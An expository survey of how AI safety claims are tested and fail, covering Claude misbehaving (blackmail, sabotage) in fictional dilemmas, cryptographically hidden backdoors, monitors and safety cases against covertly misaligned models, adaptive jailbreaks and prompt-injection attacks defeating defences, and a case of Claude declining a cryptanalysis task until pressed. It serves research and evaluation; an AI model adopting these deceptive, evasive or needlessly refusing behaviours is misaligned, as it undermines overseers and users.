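Training on a test can improve a model's score without making it much safer elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the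 AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier released model trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

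Another set of training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, looked quite unlike the tests. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did just as well on the tests as one trained on the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had about 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did better in the separate audits. Training on test-like scenarios had much the same weakness as the patches to KataGo, which stopped only particular attacks. The advice data is a hopeful sign that training can teach something more general, although the audits also cover only a sample of situations.

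### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from how close the test queries came to causing one. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a query that nearly always produces a refusal may occasionally produce a harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

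Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that in many cases it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose, for example, that −ln Q(n) halves each time n grows tenfold:

| One query in | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
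| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A test of 1,000 queries could measure the first two rows, and the formula would predict the other two. No query in the test would have more than about a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure, but the worst of 100,000 queries would have more than a one-in-three chance.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models, each both before and after safety training. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 per cent were that close and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The remaining predictions must therefore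 have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average, though most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is

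1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and how often a model with different standing instructions would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. They warn that these answers may not match the model's behavior in more open-ended tasks.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's weaknesses. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which Jones and colleagues think is only slightly further on their graphs. That may be too optimistic, since the prime-counting pattern holds for every number anyone has checked but is known to fail eventually. The method also works only if the test results show some sign of the failure.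 If a model fails only on one secret phrase, its ten worst ordinary queries may give no hint of it.

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied models that always choose the most likely next token, so repeating a question reveals nothing new. They used three small models and eight artificial sources of text, such as random English words, and tried to estimate how often each model would output a particular rare token. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling with so few runs would usually have found no cases.

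One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. If an input comes up once in a billion times in ordinary use but once in a thousand times in the search, each appearance in the search counts as a millionth of an occurrence. The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the model just before it produces an output. The better version splits these numbers into two parts that are uncorrelated in the sample and assumes they are fully independent. It can then combine the first part from each run with the second part from every other run, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

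Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it is likely to miss a failure whose inputs are hard to find. Activation extrapolation needs no such examples, but its assumption of independence may be wrong. Both also need the exact probability of each input, which nobody has for the messages people send to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees about the worst case will require new methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator based on internal activations and tests it on the same range of probabilities.

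### Flaws that no practical test can find

A dishonest developer can hide a flaw so well that no practical amount of outside testing will reveal it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this with digital signatures in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A digital signature is a string computed from a message with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time.

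Suppose h is an honest model. The developer can turn it into a model h′ that treats part of each input as a possible signature for the rest:

h′(x) = the developer's chosen output if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise.

This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish h′ from h with more than a negligible chance of success. If the tester could do no better than guess a string of 128 binary digits, a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have about a one in 10 trillion chance of finding the backdoor. The adversaries that beat KataGo learned from partial success, but a tester learns nothing from an invalid signature about how to find a valid one.

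The result applies to any model, but someone who examines the model's inner workings might still find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for testers who can see the architecture, weights and training data, but it covers only certain learning methods, which begin with randomly generated features of the input. The developer hides the backdoor by tampering with the random choices. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, and it does not show that a developer could do the same to a large language model.

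Both theorems assume that someone planted the flaw on purpose. Accidental flaws have no secret key, and nothing makes finding them as hard as forging a signature. For example, an adversary found the ring attack with far less computation than KataGo's training had taken. Backdoors planted by poisoning, where an outsider slips bad examples into the training data, may also be easier to detect, because the outsider can't write a signature check into the model and has to rely on training to create the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction.

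The theorems therefore matter most to someone who receives a model from a developer they don't trust. They do not show that searching for accidental flaws is hopeless.

### From test results to a release

Developers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. It concluded that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

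Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out a much more detailed case for Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It considers eight ways in which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could contribute to a catastrophe. One is by undermining safety research. The argument treats three kinds of misalignment separately:

| Misalignment | Main claim | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
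|---|---|---|
| Already observed | expected harm is low | likely |
| Unknown and present in most situations | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
| Unknown and present only in particular situations | expected harm is low | likely |

Two further claims are that the list of eight routes is adequate, and that the risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Nearly all of the argument in the *Risk Report* depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to intentionally undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. The LessWrong essay *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that many of the later steps take the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none. This is reasonable only if misalignment would probably have been observed. If a model can hide its faults, even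 a long record with no observed misalignment is hardly any evidence that it has none.

Anthropic argues for its safeguards on the grounds that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them where monitors are watching, and that the monitors would catch at least one, after which staff could prevent serious harm. If monitors have a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. If every attempt exploits the same gap in the monitoring, the chance may still be only 20 per cent. Repeated attempts also give less protection against irreversible harm, for which Anthropic makes a separate argument.

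Anthropic says the argument could be wrong if, for example, the models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. The LessWrong essay welcomes the attempt to make the reasoning explicit but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

A published safety case can at least be corrected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers in its first *Risk Report*, from February 2026. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its risk rating for February from very low to low, because the discovery made other unknown gaps seem more likely. In September, Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low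 rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

### Whether a bounded risk is enough

Anthropic's safety cases aim to show that a risk is low, not that it is zero. A good argument for this is that nobody can prove a large language model will never misbehave, and aviation regulators also accept a small chance of disaster. An estimate of the risk lets a developer compare models, add safeguards where they would help most and delay a release if the risk is too high. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also give developers a chance to fix rare failures before they happen.

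But "low" is a judgment, not a measured failure rate, and even a measured rate might not be low enough. If a model fails on average once in a billion queries and handles a billion queries a day, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once on any given day. This may be acceptable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if it could cause a catastrophe. A limit on the average rate also offers little protection against someone who searches for inputs that cause a failure.

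Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants more than good test results. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concerns models that try to subvert their developers' control. It argues that developers can safely continue building frontier models only if they can make four claims with confidence:

- training did not reward subversion;
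- strong tests and deliberate attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally;
- monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have lasting, deep access to a developer's systems so that they can check these claims. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) had already argued in May that tests using only inputs and outputs are becoming less reliable for detecting deception, because models can distinguish such tests from real use.

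Apollo's standard is stricter than requiring clean test results, but it still relies on empirical assurance, not proof. The third claim is a clean record, which has the usual limits as evidence. AISI reported in December that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so the fourth claim may be getting harder to support.

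## Safety claims that passed testing and later failed

Developers often support a safety claim by reporting that skilled people tried to break the system and failed. Better attackers have since retested many such systems, so their results can be compared with the original evidence. Sometimes the first tests already showed signs of a problem. In other cases the testers had done their work properly, but someone with more skill or better tools still broke the system.

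### Defences for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that identifies what a picture shows. By 2013 researchers had found that they could make classifiers misidentify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. Others proposed defences, but few lasted. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes one called defensive distillation, which was the best available, but an attack defeated it within a year.

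Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from papers that a major machine-learning conference had just accepted. These were all the accepted defences that claimed, without proof, to resist an attacker with full access to the classifier. The new attacks broke six completely and one partly. For four of the broken defences, the table gives the share of altered pictures that the classifier still identified correctly.

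| Defence | Reported by its designers | Under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding the colours (thermometer encoding), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning up the picture first (input transformations) | over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the picture closer to typical ones (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing the picture at random | 33% | 0% |

Adversarial training, in the first row, means training a classifier on altered pictures until it identifies them correctly.

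The standard attack searches step by step for changes that fool the classifier. The seven broken defences interfered with that search, but such changes still existed. The designers' own results showed signs of this in at least one case. Thermometer encoding scored 80 per cent against an attack with full access to the classifier, but only 67 per cent against pictures altered using a different classifier. Full access cannot make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been working badly. The designers of the random-resizing defence had also considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

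Researchers responded by testing new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Almost nobody did this in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had passed such tests. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

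The earlier tests often reused an attack that had beaten a previous defence, with too little thought about how to adapt it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, so the designers could have found these faults themselves. But each attack had to be tuned to its target, and no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Readers can therefore learn little about the quality of a test from the label "adaptive". Designers also have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for faults once their own attacks have failed.

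### Fixed tests for language models

Language models have made two new kinds of attack possible. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Many researchers tested defences against both using fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models.

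In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on its user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. An online competition with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

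The original tests were unlikely to reveal these faults because, as with KataGo's patches, a defence could do well just by stopping known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, however, were testing whether each defence could fail rather than how hard it was to break, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model. An ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often.

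Other researchers have found the same gap. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to half the time against defences that rarely failed on fixed tests.

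*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against a program that tried to extract secrets from a model and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The program beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent trials, the rule of three would put the leak rate below one in 5,000. However, they all came from one program, and a different attacker might do better.

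### A public trial of a stronger safeguard

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of the classifiers, AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting the guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found one.

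In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to jailbreak a guarded model, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The safeguard held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got detailed answers to all eight of the trial's questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

The public trial does not mean that the first test was badly run. Suppose attackers find a universal jailbreak on average once in 3,700 hours, as they did in the trial. The chance that 3,000 hours of testing finds none is then

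e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 44%.

By the rule of three, the clean result ruled out only a rate of universal jailbreaks above about one per 1,000 hours. This generously assumes that every hour of testing was equally useful. The two contests also differed. In the public trial, an automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. Still, the later failure was well within what the first result allowed, and Anthropic had warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

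In February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated attack that had also succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. As far as AISI knew, it was the first fully automated attack to do so. Thousands of hours of human testing are weaker evidence of safety when attacks can be automated.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the original design alongside three newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

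| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Quick first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system, which also uses the model's internal state | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. The system refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. It adds about 1 per cent to the computation required, whereas its predecessor added 23.7 per cent.

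These are real improvements in cost and convenience, but there is less evidence that security improved. If the final system were as weak as the one before it, testers would still have found no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48 per cent of the time. Even if it were as weak as the original, the chance of this result would be about 12 per cent.

The result also depends on who is attacking. Paid testers found no jailbreak that got the third design to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

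### Codes that experts could not break

Cryptographers rarely have a complete proof that a scheme is secure, so they have long trusted schemes that skilled attackers have failed to break. Designers publish a scheme, other experts attack it for years, and people gradually come to rely on it if it survives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises public competitions on this principle. The recent ones have looked for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, which could break many of those now in use.

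SIKE was a candidate in one of these competitions. In 2022, after several years of public review, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it completely. The attack took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who worked with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to give the intended security. Nobody had put HAWK into use. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also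 described the result as a weakness in the scheme in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

HAWK's reviewers had some warning, because earlier researchers had proved that a particular kind of mathematical discovery would make an attack possible but had not settled whether anyone could make that discovery for HAWK. Two years without an attack were evidence that finding one was hard for the people who had tried.

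On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic schemes that protect the internet. The companies say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They have not named the schemes or published their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much expert review the weaknesses had escaped.

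The statement adds that the weaknesses "have always existed". As with KataGo, the flaws were there before anyone knew how to exploit them. A record of failed attacks is stronger evidence of safety if the attackers would probably have found a flaw. For a scheme with a 50 per cent chance of a serious flaw, a review that finds none reduces that chance to 9 per cent if reviewers would find such a flaw nine times in ten, but only to 47 per cent if they would find it one time in ten. Nobody knows the reviewers' detection rate in advance, and the arrival of a much better attacker is a reason to think it was lower than people had assumed.

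A reputation for strength can also discourage attempts to find an attack. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, Claude would not try because it considered progress impossible. After a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas, it sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800.

The new standards rest on different mathematics, so they avoid these weaknesses. They may have others, which experts have had less time to look for. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hopes that AI attacks will, at best, lead to "real confidence" in the mathematical problems that withstand them.

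### Two incidents after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had reported a way around its safeguards and the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

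Anthropic's pre-release finding may well have been correct. Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told officials that the bypass was narrow. These claims are the company's own, although it says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. But a test for universal jailbreaks could not rule out narrower ones, and the government thought this one was serious enough to act on.

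Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The 99 per cent figure does not measure protection against other techniques.

A safety claim may also cover only a small part of what a model can do. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful ones. A model like this can look robust in its developer's report and then fail in public almost immediately, even if every figure is right.

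In the second incident, in July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Even thorough testing before release cannot show how quickly a developer's staff will act when something goes wrong.

### Safeguards that have held

Broken safeguards usually get more publicity than working ones, so a collection of failures exaggerates how often safeguards fail. The studies of image classifiers largely avoid this problem. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at the conference that met their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all the defences they had initially chosen, whatever the outcome. Across the two studies, 20 of 22 defences failed at least partly. This is strong evidence about academic defences of that period, but nobody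 has a comparable sample of the safeguards that companies use now. Public records can also understate failures, since someone who bypasses a safeguard may not disclose it.

Both defences that survived in 2018 relied on adversarial training, and their claims were modest. Under attack, one classifier still identified 47 per cent of pictures correctly and the other only 15 per cent.

AES has a much stronger record. NIST adopted it in 2001, and few ciphers have received as much scrutiny. The version Claude attacked scrambles data in ten rounds, and the improved attack works only on a weakened form with seven. It also requires 2^105 encrypted messages of the attacker's choice, which no attacker could obtain. Attacks on weakened versions show cryptographers how much safety margin is left, which a record of survival alone would not. That margin can still shrink quickly. The best earlier attack on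 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA, needed 2^98 pairs of messages, but Claude found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

Researchers similarly measure how much effort it takes to jailbreak an AI model. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but for some kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and that OpenAI added more detection systems to the model's successor, GPT-5.6.

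In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack tried, which put the likely cost above $14,000. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300. FAR.AI calls its result for the two stronger models "not a certificate of safety", because it tried only some known attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from successful attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

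## What can be proved about AI systems

Researchers can prove that a small neural network never gives a forbidden output for inputs in a stated range. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has a property as broad as "never helps anyone build a weapon". But engineers can prove properties of the ordinary software that runs a model and limits what it can do.

### How a verifier covers every input

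A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. A common type, the ReLU neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, then outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. To verify a network, someone states a range for each input and an output that must never occur.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

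h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the output must never exceed 2.5. Nobody can try all of the infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can work out limits for whole layers. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and the network at most 4. The limit of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the property. The neurons can't both output 2, because the first does so only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1.

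A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For a sum s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is never above the straight line s/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

output ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The limit is lower because the x₂ terms cancel. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how the CROWN method carries linear limits like these through a whole network.

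Since 3 is still above 2.5, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Here it can split on whether each neuron's sum is positive ("on") or not ("off").

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the property holds. If the limit had been 1.5, a search could have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives 2.

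A network's n neurons can be on or off in up to 2^n combinations. Good linear bounds make it unnecessary to check most of these separately, but the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers for large networks usually use methods that never prove anything false but sometimes give no answer.

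### How large a network they can handle

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 13 programs took part and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled almost as many. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code.

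| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | the drone stays stable within a given region |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | ten rules about which turns it recommends |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | tiny changes to a picture do not change its label |
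| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changing some or all pixels slightly does not change the label |

The largest openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers. VGG-16 also makes verifiers look more capable than they are, because it accounted for only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers have the same basic design as language models, but their designers kept them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly.

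Attempts to prove properties of real language models have so far covered only small parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, which has 124 million parameters. It tries to prove that findings about how the model processes one input still hold when the input changes slightly. In the second of the model's 12 layers, for changes of 0.001, the paper's method could certify 47.9 per cent of the cases in one test, while the CROWN method could certify 0.2 per cent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most defences for language models still have no provable guarantees, but expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

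These proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding also causes problems. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny margin. One program could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly stricter version of it, and both answers could count as correct, much as the 4×7 Go board had two correct values under different rules.

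One entrant, SobolBox, reports without proof that a property holds when its search through sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but they scored points in the same way as proofs. The organisers eventually want to require a certificate for every property that a program reports as proved.

### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

Splitting a network into cases doesn't require understanding how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether such understanding could make proofs about a network shorter. They studied single-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 have 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A computer can try all of them to get the exact accuracy, but each extra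 number in the list multiplies the work by 64.

The networks had learned to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A shorter proof can use this by checking how strongly each number draws attention away from each of the others, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, and confirming that the copying works. It must then assume the worst about everything this explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies of different lengths. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, but a more faithful explanation of the network improved the guarantee.

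Small errors with no pattern were the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each shifting the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. They usually mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total of 1. In a deeper network, these allowances accumulate from layer to layer until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The result would be a well-reasoned estimate instead of a proof, as in the Alignment Research Center's work on rare outputs.

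*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later studies that use the method. In one, from 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues examined networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a small mathematical group. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

These guarantees are much better than a test score because no unlucky sample can make them wrong. But they cover only average performance, so they offer little protection against an adversary.

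### Proofs about the software around a model

Nobody can prove from a language model's weights that a coding agent will never delete a file outside its own folder. But the agent can delete files only through requests to the operating system. If a program blocks all such requests for files outside the folder, the agent can't delete those files, whatever the model outputs. Engineers have known how to verify ordinary code like this program for decades, though it takes a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

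AI has greatly reduced the labour of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and proved that 239 of these tests would pass on every input up to a certain size.

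EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that when a fuzz-test entry point passes any file under 64 MB to an image-decoding library, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such files has more than 150 million digits, so fuzz testing could never have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have prevented the proof.

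The guarantee does not cover functions in the library that the test program never calls, or programs that run several threads at once. The decoder could turn every picture black and still satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, whereas most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described what may be the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86.

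As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has to trust Claude, because a proof checker rejects any mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models for this reason. But the theorem still has to be the one people need. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Claude Code asked a model to translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into formal logic. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes but did not show that the toolkit was correct, because a proof about the translation is little evidence about the original if the translation is wrong. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this particular problem by dealing directly with the compiled code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people use "formally verified" to mean many things.

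In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a US defence programme in which seL4 and other verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But a secure sandbox only partly contains an AI agent, because the agent could write harmful code in its own folder and a user could then run it elsewhere. A proof also would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents with hacking tests if it had assumed, as the testers did, that the computers had no internet connection.

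### Guaranteed safe AI

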